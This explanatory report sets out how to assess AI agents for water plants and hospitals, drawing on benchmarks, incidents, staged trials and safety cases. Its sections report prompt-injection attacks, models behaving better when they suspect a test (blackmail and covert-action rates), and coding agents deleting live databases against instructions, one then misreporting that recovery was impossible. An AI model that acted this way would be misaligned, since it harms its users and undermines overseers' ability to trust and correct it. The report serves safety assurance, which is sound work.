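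The safeguard fails if the program and the agent rely on the same false data, just as a dose limiter fails if it shares a faulty flow meter with the agent. When Xia corrupted the data from the solar installations, the program approved 95% of the unsafe requests. A version that also checked customers' electricity meters, which the false data did not affect, approved 3.1%. It also refused 22% of the safe requests, and every safe request it refused was within 1% of the voltage limit.

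Xia then let Claude models propose the actions. They often consulted the independent meters without being told to, as a careful engineer would. But a misleading note, or an error in the records of how equipment was connected, still led them to approve unsafe requests. When the software enforced the independent check, it blocked nearly all of these requests. Xia chose hard cases, with requests close to the voltage limit, so the percentages would probably be lower in a normal day's work.

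Agents have done worse in hospital tests than on general benchmarks. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks adapted from real consultations between family doctors and specialists. An agent searches a patient's records, decides what to do, orders tests or drugs, and writes up its reasoning. A task takes an average of 27 tool calls. The best model, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks on a single run and 28% on all three of three runs.

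If GPT-5.5 had a 46% chance of success on every task, it would have completed only about 10% of them three times in a row. It actually completed 28%, so it can do some tasks fairly dependably and others hardly ever. For a hospital, this is better than random failure if someone can tell in advance which tasks it does dependably. Liu and colleagues found errors in retrieving data, reasoning and carrying out actions, so no single fix would remove most of the failures.

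*CHI-Bench* (2026) tests agents on healthcare administration, such as deciding whether an insurer should approve a treatment, using a handbook of 1,290 documents. The best agent completed 28.0% of the tasks on one run, and no agent completed more than 20% three times in a row. When a different language model graded the top agent's work, its score fell to 21.8%. *CHI-Bench* did not thoroughly compare the agents with human staff, so we don't know how many of these tasks an experienced administrator would complete under the same rules.

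A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 57.3% of the tasks in *HealthAgentBench* (2026), which range from reading medical images to auditing patient data. It did relatively well at predicting outcomes from records and poorly at interpreting scans exactly. The three benchmarks use different tasks, so their scores don't form a trend.

None of these percentages measures how often an agent causes harm. An agent can fail a task by leaving something out of a note or by prescribing the wrong drug, and a hospital would need to count those failures separately before it could set an acceptance criterion. The tests are more useful for ruling tasks out, since an agent that completes fewer than half of its assignments isn't ready to prescribe alone, whatever mix of errors it makes.

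### Instructions hidden in the agent's data

An outsider can hide an instruction in an email, document or web page that an agent reads, and the agent may obey it as if its owner had given the order. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that an attack that would make a chatbot write something misleading can make an agent leak data or take an irreversible action. One of its examples is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have let a specially written email expose a company's data without anybody clicking on it. Microsoft has since fixed it.

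*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou and colleagues, reports the best-known measurement of such attacks, from a public competition in 2025. Participants tried about 1.8 million times to make 22 agents break their rules, and more than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or roughly one in 30. At that rate, if attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once within about 20 tries. Real attackers also learn from their failures. In later tests with the most effective attacks, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 100 attempts, and larger or more capable models were not much more resistant.

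Developers have since begun to publish similar figures in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 shows the same pattern, in which a single attempt seldom worked but an attacker who could keep trying succeeded much more often. A utility should therefore ask how many attempts an outsider could make before anyone noticed. If the agent reads every message sent to the maintenance desk, the number may be in the hundreds.

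*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) also tested hijacking, in a simulated nuclear control room. Teams of agents running a simplified plant received misleading messages, and the plant lost a critical safety function in 8.7% to 12.1% of sessions, depending on the model. The models mostly failed in different sessions, which suggests that agents built on different models could usefully check one another. But some safeguards that protected one model made another more vulnerable. A hospital or utility that changes the model inside an agent would therefore have to repeat the hijacking tests, even if it kept every safeguard in place.

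### Whether a good score carries over to real use

Hardly any published research scores an agent before it is put to work and then checks the score against its behaviour there. Rabanser and colleagues offer weaker evidence. They examine three public failures, including one in which a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and argue that their measures could have revealed each weakness beforehand. This is plausible, but they already knew what had gone wrong when they matched their measures to the failures.

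Test results don't always carry over even from one test to another. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.61 on one of the two benchmarks and 0.84 on the other. The model's success rates on those benchmarks are 62.8% and 79.5%, compared with 46% on PhysicianBench. A waterworks differs from all three benchmarks at least as much as they differ from one another, so the results may not carry over to it either.

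An agent can get a misleading score simply by finding the answers. The Princeton group audited its GAIA tests and found that agents could open a folder containing the correct answers, and that some folder names included the benchmark's name. In many cases the agent had gone straight to a website that listed the answers. The group has closed these loopholes, which show how easily testers can accidentally reveal that a task is a test.

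### When the agent recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into those from tests and those from real use. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Both were better at spotting tests in transcripts of agents at work than in ordinary chats.

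A model that can recognise a test may behave differently in one, though it need not. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues placed an agent in an invented scenario where it learned that an executive planned to replace it and also learned a damaging secret about him. They asked the model to consider first whether the situation was real. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test.

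Those figures don't prove that the belief caused the difference, because whatever made the model suspicious in some runs might also have made it more cautious. Two other studies from 2025 altered models' awareness of being tested directly. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from a user. They found that models took fewer covert actions when made more aware of being tested, and more when made less aware. After the researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid such actions, the rate in tests dropped from 13% to 0.4%, but some of that drop may have come from the model getting better at recognising tests.

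Anthropic reached a similar result with a different method. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor, the model remarked that it might be in a test. The model probably suspected a test more often than that, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. When researchers suppressed the patterns inside the model that seemed to represent this suspicion, it behaved worse in some tests.

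Developers have replaced all of these models, and the rates for current ones may be higher or lower. The effect on behaviour also varied from test to test. But the experiments show that a tester can't assume recognition makes no difference.

#### How much a pass is worth

A good score is weaker evidence of safety if unsafe agents can recognise the test. Suppose that an agent is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that a safe agent passes a test 99% of the time. An unsafe agent passes 10% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test and 99% of the time if it does. The probability that an agent is safe after passing one test then depends on how often an unsafe agent would recognise the test.

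| Chance that an unsafe agent recognises the test | Chance that it passes | Probability that an agent which passes is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 54.5% | 64% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 52% |

In the last row the test has taught the tester almost nothing.

A large set of similar tests can be much weaker evidence of safety than its size suggests. If an unsafe agent had a separate 50% chance of recognising each test, it would pass ten in a row only about once in 430 attempts, so ten passes would be strong evidence of safety. But if all the tests share a clue, such as the same invented company name, an unsafe agent either notices the clue in all of them or misses it in all of them. With a 50% chance of noticing it, even a thousand passes could not raise the probability of safety above about two thirds.

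A failed test keeps most of its value even if the agent may have suspected it was being watched, because an agent that misbehaves under observation is unlikely to do better unobserved. The exception is an agent that thinks nothing is at stake, which might do something in a test that it would never do in a real plant. It could also be dangerous for an agent to mistake a real event for a test. After hundreds of staged emergencies, it could take a real chlorine alarm for another exercise and respond less carefully.

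### Realistic environments and independent testers

The most direct remedy is to remove the clues that the agent is being tested. A utility could build its tests from its own archived work orders and sensor readings, with their misspellings, gaps and irrelevant messages, instead of from tidy invented scenarios. It could also hide the scoring. In *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026), the agent looks for combinations of failures that would overload a power grid, and a hidden program checks its report by recalculating the physics. The agent then can't pass with a report that merely looks convincing, and it has fewer signs that it is being tested.

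Realistic tests have a second advantage, which would remain even if no model could recognise a test. They include conditions that ordinary benchmarks leave out, such as time that keeps passing while the agent works, a simulator that doesn't match the plant exactly, and two instruments that disagree. An agent that does well only when time is paused isn't ready for a control room.

The utility can also estimate how much recognising a test changes the agent's behaviour by running the same tasks in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one with as few as possible. If the agent takes more shortcuts in the version with few signs, the utility should discount its other scores. If the results are the same, recognition probably had little effect on those tasks, although the agent may have recognised both versions as tests. Anthropic's method of suppressing the model's suspicion that it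 is being tested gives better evidence, but it requires access to the model's internals, which customers rarely have.

Independent testers can help even if they are no more honest than the developer. They can write tasks the developer has never seen, so the model can't have been trained on them, deliberately or otherwise. They also notice mistakes that the original testers missed. Outsiders found the error in the Princeton group's consistency formula because the group had published the formula. Other outside researchers had drawn attention to leaked answers, and the group then found similar leaks in its own tests. Independence has limited value if the testers see only a final score, so they need full records of what the agent did and, where possible, its reasoning.

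Rare emergencies will remain the hardest situations to test realistically. A utility can copy ordinary days from years of archives, but if it has never had a harmful overdose, it will have to invent one, and both the agent and the utility's staff may recognise that it is invented.

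## Incidents, usage records and staged trials

Agents have already failed in ordinary use, so a utility can learn from real emergencies as well as staged ones. The best-documented cases come from software companies, probably because programmers were among the first to give agents passwords to live systems. Most involve lost data and interrupted services rather than injuries, but a plant could lack the same safeguards that were missing in these cases.

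### Agents that deleted live systems

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its live database in April 2026. A coding agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the agent had a problem with its login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. The volume held the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, according to *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), a collection of cases from the accountancy body ICAEW.

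The agent's access token, a kind of password for software, worked in every environment, not just staging. Railway's dashboard delays deletions so that customers can cancel them, but the older interface the agent used deleted the volume immediately and without confirmation. Railway has since added the delay to that interface. PocketOS was down for more than 30 hours. Its chief executive says the company had to recover from a three-month-old backup and that customers still had gaps in their data, while Railway says it restored the data.

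The agent later wrote an apology quoting its instruction never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, and the deletion was not a git command, so the instruction, read literally, didn't cover it. A broader instruction might have helped, but a token that worked only in staging would have prevented the deletion whatever the agent decided. The apology is also weak evidence of the cause, because an explanation that a model writes afterwards may not describe what led to the action.

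In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had told it to make no more changes. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore it. Lemkin's ban on changes was only an instruction, and the agent did its development work on the live database. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones.

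*An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a third deletion. Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online course platform, asked Claude Code to help set up a new website. Because of a setup mistake on his new laptop, the automation misidentified which systems were real, and the agent erased the live platform while cleaning up duplicates. Amazon's cloud division restored his data within a day. Grigorev then added deletion protection, more backups and daily tests that the backups worked, though as Chandler points out, none of these measures changed the agent.

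Amazon disputes how much an agent contributed to an outage in December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of a *Financial Times* report, engineers let Amazon's Kiro coding agent change a customer-facing system, and Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the service for 13 hours. Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role that gave too much access, and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the outage affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers asked about it. Amazon also denies that a second outage reported by the newspaper happened.

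The two accounts of the December outage can both be true. Somebody gave the role too much access, and Kiro may then have used that access in a way few engineers would have chosen. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems, which would guard against both problems.

Excessive access would also help an attacker who hijacked a company's own AI tool. The attacker could do anything the company had allowed the tool to do, even if the tool worked perfectly.

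### What carries over to a plant

A water plant usually has alarms, interlocks and rules about who may change equipment, which a small software firm may lack. But PocketOS and Grigorev could restore at least some of what they lost, while a plant can't take back water that customers have already drunk. The cases therefore can't show how often an agent would cause harm at a water plant, but they do suggest what to check there.

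The most useful check is whether the agent's passwords give it access to more than its task requires. An agent that cleans up a test copy of the pump schedules should have no login that works on the live ones. Backups also need their own protection. PocketOS kept its recent backups on the same volume as the database, so one command destroyed both. Similarly, one faulty flow meter can give the wrong reading to both an agent and its dose limiter.

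Railway's remedy would suit only some of a plant's equipment. Holding a deletion for two days does little harm, but a district could lose its water if a pump command were delayed by an hour. For such commands, a utility needs to limit what the agent can order.

A successful test can also give false confidence if the test copy is too small. Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, tried an agent called OpenClaw on a dummy inbox before connecting it to her real email. According to ICAEW, her real inbox was much larger, and handling it caused the agent to lose her instruction to confirm before acting. It began deleting her messages, and she had to switch off her computer to stop it. A plant's test system should therefore contain as many alarms, work orders and log entries as the agent will handle in use.

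### Incident counts without a denominator

Chandler reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, identified 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI agent or chatbot acted covertly or deceptively, or did something nobody had requested. The count shows that such behaviour happens outside laboratories, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of tasks performed. If agents and chatbots had performed 7 million tasks in those six months, the rate would be about one in 10,000, but if they had performed 7 billion, it would be about one in 10 million.

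The number of cases can rise while the rate falls. If cases double while the number of tasks quadruples, the average task has become half as likely to go wrong. The rate may also rise along with the count, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which has happened.

The number of failures is uncertain too, because a failure is counted only if somebody notices it, attributes it to an agent and reports it. People will tend to miss covert actions. Attribution can be disputed, as it was at Amazon. Nolan reports that an internal Amazon document about a later series of outages originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, and that the reference disappeared before the staff meeting about the outages. Amazon has said that only one of those incidents involved AI, and that AI did not cause it.

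Incident databases can also get details wrong. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry with an AI-generated summary, describes the loss of all the company's backups. But an older backup survived, and an engineer studying the case would want to know why that one survived.

Zhu and Cai note that companies' own records can show how their systems fail but often lack the complete usage totals needed to calculate failure rates. A useful record for a utility would include the number of tasks of each kind, the agent's version and authority, and near misses as well as accidents. Until such records exist, incident reports are most valuable as a list of hazards to check, because one reliable report is enough to show that a failure is possible.

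### How much authority users grant

Some developers publish data on how people use their agents. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of Claude Code let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong.

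That is a sensible way to supervise a programmer's agent, whose mistakes are mostly reversible. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, although it relied on Claude to classify them. At a waterworks, an operator who steps in after seeing a wrong chlorine dose may be too late.

Organisations that use agents in their own operations appear to allow them less autonomy. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 306 practitioners, found that 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. About three quarters depended mainly on people to evaluate their work. Other surveys suggest less caution. In a Monte Carlo survey cited by ICAEW, 64% of enterprise leaders and engineers said their organisations had deployed agents before feeling fully prepared, though Monte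 Carlo sells monitoring tools and so has an interest in the result. In a Deloitte survey, 85% of companies intended to deploy agents but only 21% had mature policies for governing them.

These figures don't measure harm, but they suggest that people grant an agent more authority as they gain experience with it. This may be because the agent has earned it, or because nothing has gone wrong yet. The usage data can't show which explanation is right, so a plant has reason to set its conditions for granting authority before the agent starts work.

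### The record of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars provide the most complete real-world record of an AI system in a dangerous setting, partly because their crashes can be counted per mile driven. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, reported that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025. It calculated that they had 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. In an earlier journal article covering 56.7 million miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) found 85% fewer such crashes, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

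These results are strong evidence about injuries but weak evidence about deaths. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would average about 1.4 deaths over 127 million miles, with a one-in-four chance of none. For this reason, Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that Waymo's cars haven't yet driven enough miles to show whether they prevent deaths. Deciding which deaths to count is also hard. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died.

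Critics also object to the comparison itself. Waymo's own staff carried out the studies and had to estimate how many human crashes never reach the police. The human drivers in the comparison also include drunk drivers and people in old cars without modern safety features. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly addresses these objections by using insurance claims instead of police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers, and about 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

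A good average safety record has not prevented failures that affect many cars at once. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 times that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, some after a software update meant to fix the problem. That December, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker, and so many requests came at once that cars stalled in the road. A utility could face a similar backlog if its agents all request approval during the same storm.

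Waymo built its record under conditions it had limited. It maps each city before carrying passengers there and chooses which roads and weather its cars may drive in, so its record over one million miles is good evidence about the next million. An open-ended agent's work has no unit as uniform as the mile. Rewording a memo and changing a chlorine dose may each count as one task, but rewording a million memos provides no evidence about how the agent will handle chlorine. Giving an agent a new tool is a bit like sending the cars to an unmapped city, but an integrator can do it in an afternoon.

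### The stages of a trial

A staged trial can supply some of the evidence missing from the agent's record. It tests one version of the agent on known tasks while limiting the harm a failure could do. The table shows how a waterworks might arrange one.

| Stage | What the agent does | What the stage can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Proposes doses and schedules for past days | How the plant would have responded to its choices |
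| Simulation | Runs a simulated plant through storms and sensor failures | Anything the simulator gets wrong |
| Real hardware in safe conditions | Controls a real dosing pump that feeds a tank nobody drinks from | How it works with operators on a busy shift |
| Silent running | Receives live data and logs what it would do, while operators run the plant | The effects of its own actions |
| Supervised action | Acts after an operator approves | What it would do without the operator |
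| Deliberate faults | Works under supervision while engineers freeze a sensor or plant a false work order | Its response to faults nobody thought of |
| Unattended operation | Acts alone within a narrow range, at one plant | Rare disasters, except after very long use |

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC covers the early part of this sequence. The agencies advise operators to start with simple, quickly repeatable simulations on test equipment, then use more realistic systems that include real hardware. The AI should move to the working plant for further testing only after sufficient testing on those systems, and the agencies leave operators to judge what is sufficient. They also warn against exposing live data in test systems, so a utility that builds tests from its archives should first remove passwords and personal details.

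Silent running is cheap and safe, and it produces evidence quickly. If an agent proposes a dose every hour at each of 100 plants, it makes 72,000 proposals in 30 days. If none is dangerous, and the proposals are independent, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than one in 24,000 proposals is dangerous. That bound is useful but still far above the utility's target of about one harmful dose in 88 million.

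The operators' own doses are an imperfect standard for judging the agent's. When the two differ, either could be right, or both could be acceptable, so an engineer should judge them without knowing which came from the agent. Operators should not see the agent's proposals during this stage, because they might start to follow them, which would make the agent look better than it is.

Supervised action tests the operators as well as the agent. If they approve 500 requests in a row, the agent may be excellent or they may have stopped reading. The utility can check whether they are reading by inserting some plainly wrong requests, with the dose limiter in place and an engineer ready to cancel them. If operators caught only 12 of 20, their approvals would be weak evidence that the agent's other requests were safe, and the utility could estimate that its human safeguard misses about two in five such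 errors.

Deliberate faults should include withdrawing the agent without warning. Under guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, operators should plan how they would bypass or replace an AI system that fails, but such a plan is worth little until a shift has carried it out. Unattended operation should then begin at one plant, since starting at all 100 would expose every customer to any flaw the earlier stages missed.

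### Utah's prescription pilots

In January 2026 Utah began a staged trial in medicine by allowing Doctronic, an AI company, to renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The system interviews the patient about symptoms, side effects and other medicines, then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start patients on new drugs, change treatment plans or handle controlled substances. These limits make it much less open-ended than the water agent, and therefore easier to test.

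The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases with progressively lighter review by doctors. The state has since approved similar pilots. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), Legion's system renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines, and Nolla Health's system issues first prescriptions for acne creams and gels.

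| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor reviews before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | 500 patients |
| Doctor reviews a sample | 5–10% each month | Monthly random sample | Weekly sample |

Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but the list has no pass marks. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) adds only that the company must demonstrate "consistent safety" before doctors stop reviewing renewals in advance. Legion has a clearer test. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, doctors must agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions and more than 99%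 of the next 1,000.

Legion can therefore have at most four disagreements in the first 250 cases. A system with a true agreement rate of 99% would pass about nine times in ten, while one with a rate of 97% would pass about one time in eight, so the test can distinguish fairly similar systems. It is much less useful for detecting rare harm. If doctors found no dangerous renewals among all 1,250 cases, the state could be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in 420 renewals is dangerous.

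#### Results so far

Doctronic's results for the first five months would not meet Legion's standard. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. However, only the disagreements seem to have received a second review, which could raise the rate but not lower it. Doctors judged the AI overly cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them.

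Agreement with doctors is also an uncertain measure of safety. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the state's medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with one another. If two good doctors agree on only nine renewals in ten, a 98% pass mark could reject a good system or encourage reviewers to approve cases without much thought. Doctors may agree more often about Legion's list of drugs, though, which is narrower than the 191 covered by Doctronic's renewals.

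The doctors also judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the reviewer might miss it too and approve a mistaken renewal. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, but the state has begun an independent evaluation, which could reduce both problems if the evaluators contact some of the patients themselves.

About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when a user tried to mislead the system. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. It later removed one drug from the approved list. In August 2026, after seven months, a doctor was still reviewing every prescription renewal before it was issued, so the pilot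 had produced no evidence about the AI acting alone.

#### Objections from doctors

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused, saying that a doctor was checking every renewal. That is a fair defence of the supervised phase, which is meant to reveal problems while somebody can still correct them. It doesn't address the American College of Physicians' main concern, which is that in later phases the AI would approve renewals without a doctor checking them first.

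TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026) reports that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes a tool after its approval without the same scrutiny. The conditions of a trial can also change. The agreement requires doctors to review every decision for the 1,000 patients in the second phase, but Fierce Healthcare reported in August that the company would sample 10% of cases. The state may amend the plan in writing, and it should explain any change, because with only a tenth of cases reviewed, the trial would need ten times as many patients to produce the same evidence.

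### When an agent should go back a stage

Utah can modify or cancel Doctronic's pilot at any time, but the agreement's description of the phases includes no condition for making review stricter again. A utility should write such conditions before the trial begins, when nobody yet depends on the savings. These events should count:

- A protective layer blocks a dangerous command from the agent.
- The developer changes the model, or the integrator changes its tools or instructions.
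- Staff start giving the agent a kind of task that the trial did not include.
- Operators miss too many planted errors, or struggle to run the plant by hand in a drill.
- The same model causes a serious failure at another organisation, and nobody can explain why it couldn't happen here.

How far back an agent goes in the staged trials should depend on the event. A new model should repeat the simulations and a period of silent running, because much of the evidence concerned the old model. Trials of a new task can start with recorded data while the agent continues its existing work. If a sensor fails, the agent may only need to hand over to the ordinary controller until a technician replaces the sensor.

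A blocked command is harder to interpret. The agent's allowance is one dangerous command in 100 plant-years, so an agent that just meets it would issue about one a year across 100 plants. Permanently demoting the agent after any blocked command would rule out an acceptable agent, but ignoring the command would waste the best warning available. The utility could suspend unattended operation after every blocked command until engineers have found the cause. Four blocked commands in one year would be a reason to end unattended operation permanently, since an agent within its allowance would have less than a 2% chance of producing that many.

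Someone other than the agent's owner should also see the evidence. California issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and carrying the public. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Three weeks later, the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the company had not at first shown officials the full video. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. A regulator that receives a company's summary instead of the original logs may not learn that an agent should return to an earlier stage of testing.

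## Safety cases that combine the evidence

A safety case combines the evidence into one argument that the agent is safe enough for its job. The original logs of a staged trial show a regulator only how one version of the agent handled known tasks. Bench tests cover the dose limiter, a proof covers the flow calculation, and benchmark scores cover work that only partly resembles the plant's.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recounts how the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the 1957 fire at Windscale. Regulators began setting goals instead of checking plants against detailed rules, leaving the companies that built and ran the plants to show how they met those goals. The companies knew their plants best, and fixed rules tend to lag behind a fast-changing industry. Other British industries followed after disasters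 of their own: railways after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham rail crash of 1988, offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the limiter blocks at least 99 of every 100 dangerous commands". Evidence is a record that people can trust, such as a log showing that the limiter blocked all 300 excessive commands on a test bench. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a bridge between the two.

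The argument for the limiter starts with the rule of three, by which 300 successes with no failures give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The engineers must also explain why the 300 test commands resemble those the agent might send. If every test command requested ten times the maximum dose, the log would show the same 300 successes, but the limiter might still miss a dose slightly above the maximum.

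Authors of safety cases sometimes leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published template for AI developers in which evidence directly follows the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". A reader can't tell why good test results would rule out every new kind of attack.

Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, the main symbols stand for goals (the claims), strategies (the ways of dividing a goal into smaller ones) and solutions (the evidence). Another symbol marks a goal that still lacks support, so a reviewer can find the gaps without reading hundreds of pages. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

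### The BIG argument

Habli and colleagues at the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy designed BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded), a pattern for assembling a whole safety case for an AI system. A balanced case weighs safety against other values, such as fairness and people's control over their own lives. An integrated case connects technical claims about a model to claims about the people and equipment around it. A grounded case follows established practice by starting from hazards. The pattern links an ethical argument, an argument about the whole system, and arguments about each model inside it.

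In the ethical argument, the utility would have to show that it shares the agent's benefits and remaining risks fairly, including that no group bears risk without benefit. If the utility kept all the savings on electricity, its customers would bear risk without benefit, and the case would fail however well the limiter worked.

The system argument covers the agent, the plant, the operators and the protective layers. The utility has to show that the system stays safe within its operating envelope and when conditions leave it. It then derives requirements from each hazard. Habli and colleagues illustrate this with a satellite that looks for wildfires. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire, so the system must detect 95% of the active fires it images, locate them to within 200 metres and report them within three hours of their start. The other hazard is that crews go to a fire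 that doesn't exist, so the system may raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. Engineers have to set these limits together, because a more sensitive detector usually raises more false alarms.

The description of the system must also match how people actually work. In intensive care, a nurse may give an urgent drug before the doctor has time to write the prescription. An AI system that required the prescription first would follow the hospital's written procedure but could delay treatment.

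The utility's demand-forecasting model has one purpose, so the utility can base its safety argument on the model's training data and its accuracy at these plants. The language model inside the agent is general-purpose, so evidence about it comes mainly from capability tests, audits and red-teaming, and the developer will usually hold most of that evidence. Habli and colleagues object to judging such a model in isolation, because the harm it can do depends on who uses it and what other resources they have.

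At important points in the diagram, the pattern requires a separate argument about confidence. For example, a utility that lists its hazards must also explain how it searched for them and who reviewed the list. The pattern provides a good outline, but the utility has to fill in most of the details.

### A template for systems that keep changing

A utility that rents a language model often can't freeze it the way an aircraft maker can freeze flight software that regulators have certified, because the developer may update the model without notice. Lee and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, designed reusable templates for safety cases with this problem in mind. Someone writing a safety case chooses a type for each claim, argument and piece of evidence, then fills in the details.

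A claim may assert a property outright (for the water agent, "harmful overdoses will be rarer than one in 10,000 plant-years"), assert it under a constraint ("the agent is safe while the limiter works") or concern a capability ("the agent cannot change the limiter's settings"). Arguments include demonstrations, comparisons with another system, causal explanations, and reasoning about risks or norms. Evidence may come from experiments, expert judgement, formal proof, records of use, study of the model's internal mechanisms or other sources. Lee and colleagues deliberately let these types overlap. The types are most useful as a checklist. If an author has only experiments to support a claim about rare disasters, the template makes the lack of other evidence easy to see.

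Lee and colleagues combine the templates into patterns for four common problems: abilities that developers discover only through testing, tasks with no agreed right answer, thresholds for acceptable risk, and frequent updates. The pattern for updates links each claim to current measurements and the version that produced them. If the developer replaced the water agent's model, the utility could see immediately that its evidence about the agent's behaviour was out of date but its evidence about the limiter was still valid.

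They also propose a registry of checked safety cases, shared across agencies and sectors, which would let oversight bodies compare systems and trace changes. But if 100 utilities start from the same shared list of hazards, they may all overlook the same hazard.

### A short safety case for the water agent

The utility's top claim might be: "While this version of the agent sets chlorine doses behind the limiter at our 100 plants, harmful overdoses will happen no more than once in 10,000 plant-years." Underdosing and loss of pressure would need their own top claims. Five claims could support the overdose claim.

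| Subject | Claim | Evidence that could support it | Events that would reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | The utility has identified every credible route to a harmful overdose | Hazard analysis by engineers and operators; incident reports from other organisations | A near miss by an unlisted route; a new kind of task |
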